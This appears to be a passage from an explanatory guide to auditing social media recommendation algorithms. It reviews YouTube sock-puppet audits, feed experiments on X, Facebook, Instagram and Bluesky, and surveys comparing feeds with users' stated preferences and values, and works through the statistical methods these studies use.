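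*Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) found that YouTube mostly recommends videos that match a partisan user's politics and leads some users to conspiracy and extremist channels. Two months later, Hosseinmardi and colleagues reported that YouTube's recommendations have, if anything, a moderating influence.

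| | Haroon and colleagues | Hosseinmardi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What does YouTube recommend to accounts with a given political history? | Do people watch more partisan videos than the recommender alone would supply? |
| Accounts | 100,000 puppets, not logged in | Over 150 Google accounts, logged in and reused |
| History | 100 videos of one political leaning, for 30 seconds each | 60 videos that a real person watched, for half as long as the person did (at most ten minutes) |
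| Partisan score | For each video, based on whom the people who shared it on Twitter follow | For each channel, based partly on data from Reddit |
| Date | Submitted in August 2022 | Experiments in early 2023 |

Haroon and colleagues trained puppets in five categories from very left to very right. For very-right puppets, the first video on the homepage was also very right 65.5% of the time, and for very-left puppets it was very left 58.0% of the time. The puppets then followed up-next recommendations for 20 steps. The share from channels on existing lists of "problematic" ones rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of the puppets encountered at least one. (The two figures are compatible, because even a 2% chance at each of 20 steps gives a one-in-three chance of at least one.)

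The drift towards extremes was slight. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average score of the very-right videos that very-right puppets saw rose from 0.77 to 0.79. The proportion of very-right videos was 37% higher at the end of the trail than at the start, but it had been 70% higher at the first step, so it did not grow steadily. The trail also started from a random training video that the auditors had chosen, not from a recommendation.

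Most of the apparent conflict arises because auditors are answering different questions. Suppose very-right videos make up 80% of what a committed partisan watches, 50% of what YouTube recommends to that person, and 10% of what it recommends to a centrist. An auditor comparing the two users' recommendations would correctly find that YouTube caters to partisans, while one comparing the partisan's recommendations with the partisan's viewing would correctly find that YouTube has a moderating influence.

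Haroon and colleagues' figures fit this pattern. The very-right puppets had watched only very-right videos, yet just 48.0% of the top eight videos on their homepages were very right. A person who kept watching only very-right videos would have watched about twice as many of them as a bot that picked from the homepage at random, so Hosseinmardi and colleagues' formula would count the homepage as moderating. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, a co-author of both the counterfactual-bot paper and the simulation of the amplification paradox, told Tech Policy Press (*New study suggests rightwing bias in YouTube recommendation algorithm*) that the audit was of high quality and indicated that following the "algorithmic rabbit hole" does increase recommendations of extreme content. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what real users click on.

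The choice of users explains some of the remaining differences between audits. Some sock puppets watch 100 political videos in a row from one side. Few people do this, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues object that such puppets assume more extreme viewing than any real user's. Login status may also matter. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that how closely recommendations matched the viewing history differed between logged-in accounts and logged-out browsers, whereas Chandio and colleagues had found no significant difference. Sock-puppet audits do not all reach the same conclusion. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes an audit with 360 bots and six political personas, in which YouTube steered users away from the extremes.

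When the studies were done explains little of this disagreement. In 2019 YouTube changed its algorithm and said the change had reduced viewing of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50% to 70%. The change may be why older accounts of radicalisation differ from recent findings, but nobody outside the company can run the old system to check. Techdirt's *Yet Another Study Debunks The ‘YouTube’s Algorithm Drives People To Extremism’ Argument* (2023) reports that a study of real users in 2020 found no sign of YouTube sending people down rabbit holes. Haroon and colleagues probably collected their data after the change as well, so it can't explain why their results differ from those of Hosseinmardi and colleagues, although smaller changes between the two studies might. Later experiments on people, which the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* summarises,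 also found limited effects.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues compare average partisan scores, which can fall even while 2% of recommendations lead to conspiracy channels. Their finding of moderation therefore doesn't contradict Haroon and colleagues' finding about those channels. An auditor concerned with rare but harmful videos should count them directly.

The studies also differ on centrist users. For Haroon and colleagues' centrist puppets, the first homepage recommendation was right or very right 44.4% of the time, centrist 30.1% of the time, and left or very left in the remaining quarter. A small group of puppets that had watched equal amounts of very-left and very-right content also received mostly right-leaning recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' bots with centrist histories watched videos with scores close to zero whichever rule they followed. The difference could come from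 the scoring, because Hosseinmardi and colleagues count every channel within one standard deviation of the average as centrist, and the average YouTube channel need not be in the middle of American politics. Scoring both sets of recommended videos by the same method would show whether YouTube's recommendations to centrists actually differed between the studies.

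## Experiments that change real users' feeds

Marta's auditor may know how many road accident videos the platform shows her, and roughly how much the algorithm adds to what she chooses, but still can't say whether the videos make her more anxious. Test accounts can't answer this because they have no moods or opinions for a feed to change. To measure a feed's effect on people, a researcher has to change real users' feeds, choose at random who gets the change, and ask everyone the same questions afterwards.

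Outsiders have found two ways to change users' feeds without the platform's help. They can pay users to switch to another feed that the platform already offers, which tests the platform's algorithm as a whole. Or they can ask users to install a browser extension that reorders posts before they appear on the screen, which tests the effect of a particular kind of post. The best-known experiments concern politics, but an auditor could use either method to study anxiety.

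### Paying users to switch feeds

In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"). In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active US users to one of the two for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They recruited participants through the polling company YouGov and asked which feed each person already used before assigning them. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to the assigned feed and returning for a final survey, which 4,965 of them completed.

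The study contains two experiments because participants started on different feeds. Among the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, it measures the effect of turning the algorithm on by comparing those assigned to switch with those assigned to stay. Among the other 3,759, it measures the effect of turning it off.

Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved an index of their political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If scores follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. The index combines questions about policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. For example, 25.2% of those assigned to the algorithm called the investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological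 feed. The effect appeared mainly among Republicans and independents. Party identification and affective polarisation (liking one's own party and disliking the other) did not change.

Turning the algorithm off changed the index by 0.017 standard deviations, which was not significant (p = 0.453). This alone doesn't prove that the effects differ, because one estimate can reach significance and another miss it by chance. But if turning the algorithm off undid the effect of turning it on, the two estimates would sum to about zero. They sum to 0.141, nearly three standard errors from zero, judging by the published p-values.

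### Non-compliance and dropout

Some participants didn't use the feed they had agreed to use. In the final survey, 85% said they had kept to it always or most of the time. Among those who ran an extension that recorded the setting, the figure was 89%.

Gauthier and colleagues mainly report the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not participants complied. If conservatives enjoy the algorithmic feed more and drift back to it, an analyst who compared people by the feed they actually used would mistake their politics for an effect of the feed. Random assignment prevents this bias in the intention-to-treat comparison, but non-compliance shrinks the measured effect.

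Suppose a researcher assigns 100 people to an algorithmic feed and 100 to a chronological one. In each group, 70 people use whichever feed they are assigned, 15 always use the algorithmic feed, and 15 always use the chronological feed, so 85% of each group uses the assigned feed. Using the algorithmic feed raises the share of people who agree with some statement from 20% to 30%. The 30 people who ignore the assignment use the same mix of feeds in both groups, so on average they add nothing to the difference between the groups. Of the other 70, 21 agree in the algorithmic group and 14 in the chronological group. The groups therefore differ by 7 percentage points, which is less than the feed's actual effect of 10 points.

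To recover the effect on people who comply, the researcher divides by the difference in use:

effect on compliers = intention-to-treat effect ÷ (share of the algorithmic group using the algorithm − share of the chronological group using it)

Here that is 7 ÷ (0.85 − 0.15) = 10. The formula assumes that assignment is random and affects opinions only through the feed. This second assumption would fail if, for example, being asked to switch annoyed people and changed their answers. The formula also assumes that nobody does the opposite of what the researcher asks, and that one participant's feed doesn't influence another's opinions.

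Participants on X reported 85.4% compliance, which makes the difference in use about 0.71. An intention-to-treat effect of 0.124 then implies an effect on compliers of about 0.175. Gauthier and colleagues describe their two sets of estimates as very similar, but if the people who started on the chronological feed complied at the average rate, the effect on compliers would be about 40% larger than the intention-to-treat effect. It would be larger still if participants overstated their compliance.

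Dilution also makes an experiment more expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the 5% level, each group needs about 15.7 ÷ d² people. An effect of 0.175 requires 513 people per group if everyone complies, but once non-compliance has diluted it to 0.124, it requires 1,021. (Adjusting for people's answers before the experiment reduces both numbers.)

Dropout is a different problem because it can make the groups unlike each other. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 18% did not complete the last. The paper also gives a figure of 21.8%, which may include people who left partway through the first survey. Dropout was almost equal for the two feeds, but slightly higher among people assigned to switch feeds (22.7%) than among those assigned to stay (20.9%).

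Lee bounds show how much unequal dropout could bias the estimated effect. The stayers finished at a rate of 79.1% and the switchers at 77.3%, so about 2.3% of the stayers who finished would presumably have quit if they had been assigned to switch. Since nobody knows which ones, the researcher removes the 2.3% with the most conservative answers and recalculates the effect, then puts them back and does the same with the most liberal 2.3%. The true effect should lie between the two results, provided that being assigned to switch never makes anyone more likely to finish. If the answers follow a bell curve, each removal shifts the stayers' average by just under 0.06 standard deviations, so an effect of 0.12 would become a range of roughly 0.07 to 0.18. Gauthier and colleagues calculated bounds from their own data and concluded that dropout doesn't explain their results.

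### Do followed accounts explain the asymmetry?

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm introduces people to new accounts, which they follow and keep seeing after they turn the algorithm off. The same process makes a chronological feed an unreliable baseline.

An extension saved the first 100 posts in each volunteer's two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feeds and 14.6% of the chronological ones. Political activists wrote 27.3% of the posts in the algorithmic feeds and 21.5% in the chronological ones, while news organisations wrote 11.3% and 26.7%.

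The researchers could also see whom 2,387 participants followed. Among those who had started on the chronological feed, the paper reports that the likelihood of following any conservative account was 11.7% in the group assigned to the algorithm and 8.0% in the group assigned to stay. The reported margin of error is too small for a yes-or-no outcome among 556 people, so these figures are more likely to be the conservative share of the accounts that people followed.

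By the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had turned the algorithm on than in the feeds of those who had not (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5). There was no such difference beforehand. When people turned the algorithm off, they saw more posts from news outlets, but the share from conservative accounts did not change significantly.

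This is good evidence that the algorithm changes whom people follow. It is weaker evidence that following those accounts changed their opinions, because the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to follow or unfollow an account. Seven weeks of algorithmic posts may have changed people's opinions directly, and they may then have followed accounts that suited their new views.

The experiment also did not turn the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. The persistence is inferred from a different group, who had already used the algorithm for an unknown time. People who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news. Weighting the two groups to resemble each other did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may differ in unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

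A follow-up experiment could test the explanation directly. After seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, all participants would return to the chronological one, and a randomly chosen half would unfollow the accounts they had added during those weeks. If those accounts sustain the change in opinion, the change should fade faster among the participants who unfollowed them.

### Reordering posts with a browser extension

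Switching feeds changes many things at once. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only how many hostile political posts people saw on X. Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method in detail.

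When a participant opened the "For you" feed, the extension intercepted the batch of about 35 posts from X and sent it to the researchers' server. One model picked out the political posts. GPT-3.5 then checked each one for eight attitudes, including dislike of opposing partisans, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. The server returned the reordered feed after about three seconds, and the control groups had the same delay.

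Two experiments ran in parallel, each with its own control group. In one, the server moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it inserted hostile posts from the feeds of participants with the same politics, which raised exposure by 23%. The ten-day study began with three days of unaltered feeds, and 1,256 people completed it in the summer of 2024.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Reducing hostile posts made them 2.11 degrees warmer (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and adding such posts made them 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Each result is only just statistically significant, but if neither change had any effect, the chance of both experiments producing a significant result in the predicted direction would be less than one in a thousand.

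The similar effect sizes are puzzling because the two changes were so unequal. Participants saw about 158 posts a day, roughly 17 of them hostile, so the 91% cut removed about 15 hostile posts and the 23% increase added about four. The added posts may each have had more effect because the server chose them from the 100 most hostile ones available. The intervals are also wide enough that the true effects could differ severalfold.

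Participants also felt less angry and sad while scrolling when they saw fewer hostile posts, and angrier and sadder when they saw more. These differences had disappeared by the final survey, a day after the experiment ended. An auditor interested in Marta's anxiety should therefore ask about it within the feed as well as afterwards. Piccardi and colleagues inserted short questions into the feed that looked like posts.

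Piccardi and colleagues' experiments show how hostile posts affect people, but not whether X's algorithm promotes such posts. Political posts received more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts received no more than moderate ones. To blame the algorithm, an auditor would also need evidence of amplification. The experiments' narrower design may explain why they found an effect on feelings towards the other party when Gauthier and colleagues found none. Switching feeds, as Gauthier and colleagues did, changed the share of political posts by only a few percentage points, whereas Piccardi and colleagues' extension removed nine-tenths of one kind of hostile political post.

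*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. It tested five ways of promoting constructive posts or adding news, with 9,386 participants in all. Taken together, the five reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations (p < 0.05). Participants felt warmer towards the other party but cooler towards their own, and reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

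Polarisation was one of ten preregistered outcomes, of which three were significant. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce three or more significant results in about one in 90 such studies. The interventions therefore probably had some effect, although the evidence on polarisation alone is modest.

Dropout was much heavier than in the shorter experiments. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 3,739 answered the last survey. The analysis also excluded anyone who removed the extension within a week. This departs from a strict intention-to-treat comparison, and it matters because some people might have removed the extension because they disliked their new feed. Stray and colleagues found no difference in dropout between the groups, which is reassuring, but different kinds of people could still have left each group.

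Extensions are also limited by device. Simon Makin writes in *Scientific American* that the tool Piccardi and colleagues built works only in browsers, while most people use social media on their phones. Gauthier and colleagues avoided this limit because X offered both feeds in its app.

Some platforms let researchers build the feed themselves. In a Northwestern University study of outrage around the 2024 election, researchers randomly assigned 2,000 Bluesky users to one of three custom feeds for eight weeks. Users of the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party than users of the chronological feed did. Their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. The researchers controlled every ranking rule, so a company could not change the algorithm halfway through.

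### The Facebook and Instagram experiment

Meta's algorithm changed during the largest of these experiments, which took place around the 2020 US election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with the company to move a random group of consenting users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) puts the sample at about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

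The chronological feed substantially reduced the time people spent on both platforms. It also showed them more political content and more untrustworthy content, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Yet the researchers found no significant change in affective polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Participants | Length of the change | Effect on feelings between parties |
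|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Algorithm off | About 44,000 | Three months | None detected |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm on or off | 4,965 | Seven weeks | None detected |
| X, 2024 | Fewer or more hostile political posts | 1,256 | Seven days | About two degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |
| Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Five alternative rankings | 9,386 | Up to six months | Polarisation 0.027 standard deviations lower |

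The results conflict less than they appear to. Guess and colleagues tested only the effect of turning the algorithm off, and Gauthier and colleagues also found that turning it off had no effect on attitudes. If algorithms influence people partly by changing which accounts they follow, an experiment on people who already use an algorithmic feed could easily miss that influence.

These experiments can also be too imprecise to detect small effects. Reason's *our news feeds ourselves* (2023) quotes Guess and colleagues as saying their findings "rule out even modest effects". The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) objects that this depends on what counts as modest. The confidence intervals for affective polarisation were about 0.03 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so an effect as small as the one Stray and colleagues reported could have gone undetected.

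Affective polarisation in the United States has grown by about 1.1 standard deviations over the past 40 years, or 0.028 a year. Participants answered the attitude questions after an average of about six weeks, and the national trend would add roughly 0.003 standard deviations in that time. Even if feed algorithms caused the whole trend, and switching to a chronological feed stopped it at once, the experiment would not have detected such a small difference.

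A separate dispute concerns the algorithmic feed used as the comparison. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to limit misinformation about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% from early November. Readers could therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation.

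In the original paper, Guess and colleagues partly addressed this by acknowledging that their results might have differed with another ranking system. Bagchi and colleagues reply that this caveat doesn't cover a comparison feed that changed during the experiment. The argument has since widened to industry control of research. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, addressed to two co-authors of the Facebook experiment, objects that none of the collaboration's original publications explicitly mentioned the measures.

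Random assignment remains valid despite the changes. The experiment still compares a chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook ran during those months, but that algorithm may not represent the one used in an ordinary year.

A rough calculation suggests that, without Meta's changes, the algorithmic feed would have reduced the untrustworthy share by between 22% and 32% relative to the chronological feed, instead of 41%. Guess and colleagues reported that the share was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed, so if the chronological share is 100, the algorithmic share is 59.1. If Meta's changes lowered the algorithmic share by 24% throughout the experiment, it would otherwise have been 59.1 ÷ 0.76, or about 78. If they applied only from 3 November, which covers 51 of the 91 days, it would have been about 68. This estimate assumes that the whole 24% drop came from Meta's changes, that the chronological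 feed was unaffected, and that the drop would be the same under both studies' definitions of untrustworthy content.

The changes probably matter less for the attitude results. Six weeks after the 24 September start was early November, so most of the exposure before a typical answer preceded the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured. But the exact start dates of most of the 63 changes aren't public, and some may have been earlier.

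### Effects that need more time or more people

A week or even three months may be too short for some effects to develop. *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* suggests that the fall in use on Meta's platforms could have reinforced itself, because people who log in less also post less, then receive fewer likes and comments, and so have less reason to return. An experiment that stopped after a week would miss most of this. Effects can also fade, as the anger and sadness did on X, so an auditor should measure outcomes at several points instead of extrapolating from one.

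Other effects depend on how many people's feeds change. If five of a video maker's 100,000 viewers take part in an experiment, the maker won't notice and will keep making the same videos. If the platform changed the ranking for all 100,000, some kinds of video might stop being worth making. The political scientist Kevin Munger argues that this feedback from audiences to producers is by far the largest effect of social media, and that researchers who experiment on individual users are looking for effects in the wrong place. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* makes the same objection to the Facebook experiment.

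As in Twitter's holdout experiment, participants may also influence people in the control group, which would shrink the measured effect. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them for everyone, but their experiment can't test that.

Cunningham estimates that the total effect of social media on polarisation could be 10 or 20 times as large as the effects these experiments would measure. He calls the estimate rough, and he has other reasons to doubt that social media caused most of the increase in polarisation. Polarisation in the United States had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, it grew fastest between 1996 and 2012 among the groups least likely to use the internet, and many other countries show no similar rise.

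To capture these wider effects, a researcher would have to randomise whole communities, so that most people who see and respond to each other's posts get the same version of the feed. That usually requires the platform's cooperation. Marta's auditor could recruit volunteers, rank accident videos lower for half of them, and learn whether those people become less anxious. This would not show whether people would film fewer accidents if the platform stopped rewarding the videos everywhere.

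## Comparing feeds with what users say they want

If Marta complained about the accident videos, the company could answer that she watches them to the end. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour revealed preferences, and have traditionally trusted them more than stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked. Marta says she wants cooking videos, but an engagement-ranked feed learns mainly from what she does. To find out whether the feed also matches her stated preferences, the auditor has to ask her what she wants.

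### Asking about each post

The auditor collects two feeds from the same person at the same time, one algorithmic and one baseline. The person then rates the posts in random order, without knowing which feed each came from. A person who dislikes most posts will rate both feeds low, so their harshness doesn't skew the comparison.

Suppose the question is "Do you want to see posts like this?", and "yes" scores 1, "indifferent" 0 and "no" −1. For each person,

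gap = average rating of the algorithmic feed − average rating of the baseline feed

If Marta answers "yes" to four of ten algorithmic videos and "no" to five, that feed averages −0.1. If she answers "yes" to five of ten baseline videos and "no" to two, the baseline averages 0.3, and her gap is −0.4. The auditor averages the gaps across participants, then uses a paired permutation test to check whether chance could explain the result. The test repeatedly swaps the two feeds' labels for randomly chosen participants, which reverses the sign of their gaps.

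Smitha Milli and colleagues used such a design in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a preregistered audit of Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked timeline, covering the screen so the person couldn't read them in advance. The researchers used Twitter's API to collect the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed.

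For each tweet, participants said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, what emotions its author expressed and how it made them feel. If they considered the tweet political, they also judged whether it was hostile to the author's political opponents, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side. GPT-4 separately answered the questions about the tweets' content, with similar results.

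| Outcome | Ranked timeline compared with chronological, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Reader's own anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Hostility to the author's opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

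In the ranked timeline, 62% of the political tweets expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to opponents, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological one. The researchers tested 26 outcomes, and every result that was significant at the 5% level remained significant after a strict correction for multiple testing.

Participants slightly preferred the ranked timeline overall, so the audit doesn't support a claim that people disliked Twitter's ranking in general. They liked its political tweets less, but the difference was small, at 0.18 standard deviations. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8, that would be equivalent to 14 of every 100 political tweets dropping one step, for example from "yes" to "indifferent".

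Milli and colleagues expected the ranked timeline to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. They reasoned that platforms test their algorithms to find those that keep users coming back, and assumed that positive emotions would encourage people to return. Readers felt happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

Users may dislike the political tweets partly because some come from their political opponents. Tweets from the other side made up 16% of political tweets in the ranked timeline and 11% in the chronological one, while the share from the reader's own side was about the same in both. On this measure, Twitter's algorithm was not putting people in a filter bubble.

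Participants had to read tweets they might normally have scrolled past, so the measured reactions may be stronger than those in ordinary use. They were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey, and more of them were Democrats (56%, compared with 43%).

### Ranking the same tweets by stated preference

The researchers also used the ratings to simulate a different feed. They sorted each person's roughly 20 tweets by how much the person wanted to see them and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This stated-preference timeline was less partisan and less hostile than the one Twitter ranked, and contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness.

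But it became less partisan almost entirely by leaving out tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. The two timelines did not differ significantly in how they made readers feel about either side.

Milli and colleagues also tested a version of the rule that put the less hostile tweet first when two had the same rating, instead of choosing at random. Ties are common with only three possible ratings, so this change greatly reduced hostility without giving people more tweets from their own side.

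The simulation has an advantage over a real platform because it ranks tweets by users' actual answers, which a platform would have to predict. But Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen about half of the 20 tweets, which puts the simulation at a disadvantage because there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to promote.

Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which 18 experts on seven large platforms agreed that many platforms predict users' survey answers and include the predictions in their rankings, and that this can improve user retention. Engagement still dominates the rankings, partly because survey answers are much scarcer than engagement data. An auditor with access to internal data should ask for the survey results, which may already show which posts people engage with but say they don't want.

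### Comparing a feed with a person's values

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, argue for asking people about their broader preferences, because people can't rate everything they see and their ratings of a few posts are hard to apply to others. An auditor can ask people what matters to them in life and use a language model to judge which posts express those values.

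In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values that 715 US users of X reported with the values expressed in their feeds in September and October 2024. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, tradition, hedonism and the security of society. Participants reported their own values in a survey, and a browser extension collected their "For You" and "Following" feeds. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values that each post expressed.

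For each value, the researchers estimated whether expressing it made a post by a followed account more or less likely to reach the "For You" feed. X gave the biggest boost to posts about tradition, following rules and the security of society. It demoted posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature.

To compare these results with a person's own values, they used Spearman's rank correlation. If n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's two ranks,

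ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Suppose a user ranks caring first, followed by nature, independent thought, tradition and security. If these values rank third, fifth, second, first and fourth by how much the algorithm promotes them, the differences in rank are 2, 3, 1, 3 and 1. Their squares add up to 24, so ρ = 1 − 144 ÷ 120 = −0.2.

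With 19 values, two random rankings often produce a correlation of 0.2 or more in either direction, so one user's result means little. The average over all participants is much more precise. It was −0.150, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.169 to −0.132, so X tended to promote values that users ranked lower. The correlations for each party also suggest where the mismatch arises:

| Compared with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
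|---|---|---|
| Posts by followed accounts | about 0.30 | about 0.30 |
| What the algorithm promoted among those posts | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| What the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| What the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| What the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Participants followed accounts that broadly shared their values, so their choice of accounts doesn't explain the mismatch. They also underestimated the mismatch. When the researchers asked which values they thought the algorithm promoted, their answers correlated slightly and positively with their own values in both parties.

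A preregistered replication found −0.199 for Democrats and +0.037 for Republicans. The mismatch for Democrats is therefore fairly secure, but for Republicans even the sign is uncertain, which makes ratios between the two misleading. Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike* says the promoted content is more than four times more misaligned for Democrats. That is correct for the main study's figures but makes no sense for the replication, where the two figures have opposite signs.

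The partisan gap could also arise if X ranks posts the same way for both parties. If Republicans care more about tradition and security, a rule that promotes those values for everybody will match Republicans' values better. An auditor could test this by comparing Democrats' values with what the algorithm promotes in Republicans' feeds. If the correlation is still about −0.23, the gap comes from the users' values rather than from a difference in treatment.

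### Did replies cause the mismatch?

Epstein and colleagues propose that replies are responsible. People like and repost what they agree with, but they often reply to argue. If the ranking treats a reply as a strong sign of interest, it will show them more posts to argue with, and they will reply to some of those too. The researchers suggest that Democrats are more prone to this loop because more of the posts they reply to clash with their values.

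Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded likes, reposts and replies, but a large weight could make them dominant. Suppose all the other actions were likes and a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. For every 100 actions, replies would contribute 6.8 × 27 = 184 points and likes 93, so replies would supply about two-thirds of the total. (This is only a rough guide, because the ranking score uses predicted actions.)

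Twitter published the figure of 27 more than a year before the researchers collected the feeds, so it may have been out of date. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that even the 2025 release did not contain the values used in the running system.

The size of the mismatch is harder to explain. If the algorithm had learned only from replies, one might expect it to promote values about as badly matched as those in the posts people replied to. The correlations would then be about −0.07 for Democrats and +0.06 for Republicans, but the measured correlations were −0.229 and −0.041. Including likes and reposts makes the discrepancy larger.

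Part of the discrepancy could be measurement error. The analysis of users' own engagement had only 961 labelled actions, from 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the estimates for replies depend on about 65 actions. Errors in such a small sample tend to pull correlations towards zero, so the posts people reply to could clash with their values more than the table suggests. A feedback loop could also enlarge a small initial mismatch.

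Other people's behaviour may also explain the mismatch between feeds and users' values. The ranking responds to a post's popularity, and Epstein and colleagues found that the most liked and reposted posts on X matched participants' values less well than the posts participants themselves liked and reposted. Popular posts also matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. A Democrat who never replied to anything might therefore still get a poorly matched feed.

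The researchers recorded engagement during the 24 hours after they collected the feeds, so the replies they counted can't have shaped those feeds. The replies can only indicate how the same people probably behaved earlier. The paper describes its findings as consistent with the theory and calls for a causal test with a larger sample, although the Fast Company article calls the weighting of replies "the smoking gun".

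One such test would ask a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers to go a month without replying to posts they disagree with, while everyone otherwise used X as usual. If replies cause the mismatch, the feeds of those who stopped should move closer to their values. Sock puppets would be harder to justify, because their public replies would start arguments with real people.

### X's response

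X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment, but Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded in a post. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Bier confirmed the study's central idea and said the problem had since been fixed. He said the reply predictor, the part of the model that estimates how likely a user is to reply, had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait (posts designed to make them angry). According to Bier, X gave the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts in July 2026, which reduced ragebait roughly tenfold.

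This is probably the change described in Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, which quotes Bier calling it a "small tweak" in favour of mutuals (people who follow each other). If so, the boost may be smaller than it sounds. In the weights X published in August, a predicted reply counts for 5 points, plus 15 between mutuals, so a mutual's reply gets four times the usual weight rather than fifteen. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's reading of the code X released in December, still gives 20 points for a reply between mutuals.

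Bier's statement is valuable because he could see X's internal data and was admitting a fault. But he claims both that the reply predictor was the main cause and that the change cut ragebait about tenfold, and X would need to release different data to confirm each claim.

To check the tenfold reduction, an auditor would need X's definition of ragebait, the error rates of the method used to label it, and ragebait's share of impressions among users randomly assigned to the old and new rankings. Comparing June with August would give weaker evidence, because the news changes too. The auditor would also want results for different groups of users, because an average could hide different results for people whose friends post most of the ragebait they see.

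Even a confirmed reduction in ragebait would not prove that the reply predictor had been the main cause. Suppose friends' posts fill 30 of 100 places in a feed, and 20 of the other 70 are ragebait. If a boost gives friends 93 places and the proportion of ragebait in the other seven is unchanged, only two ragebait posts remain. Ragebait has fallen tenfold because strangers' posts have less room. Any large enough boost for friends' posts would do this, whether or not it involved replies.

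X could test the cause by re-ranking the posts from a sample of past feed requests with the reply prediction removed, then repeating this for each of the other predictions. If the reply prediction contributed most, removing it should reduce ragebait near the top of the feed more than removing any other. A live experiment could compare the July change with a boost that raised friends' posts by the same amount without using predicted replies.

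Outsiders could repeat the study of values with new volunteers, but this would test Bier's claims only indirectly. Epstein and colleagues measured promotion only among posts from accounts that users follow, while ragebait can also come from strangers. The July change could still affect their measure, because it favours friends over politicians and journalists who don't follow the user back.

### Why survey answers are not the truth about a person's interests

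Users may give answers that make them look good. A user might say they want cooking videos because they are embarrassed to admit an interest in car crashes. Someone who says they want less politics may still be glad, on reflection, to have seen a particular political post. A gap between what users say and what they do therefore doesn't show which the feed should follow.

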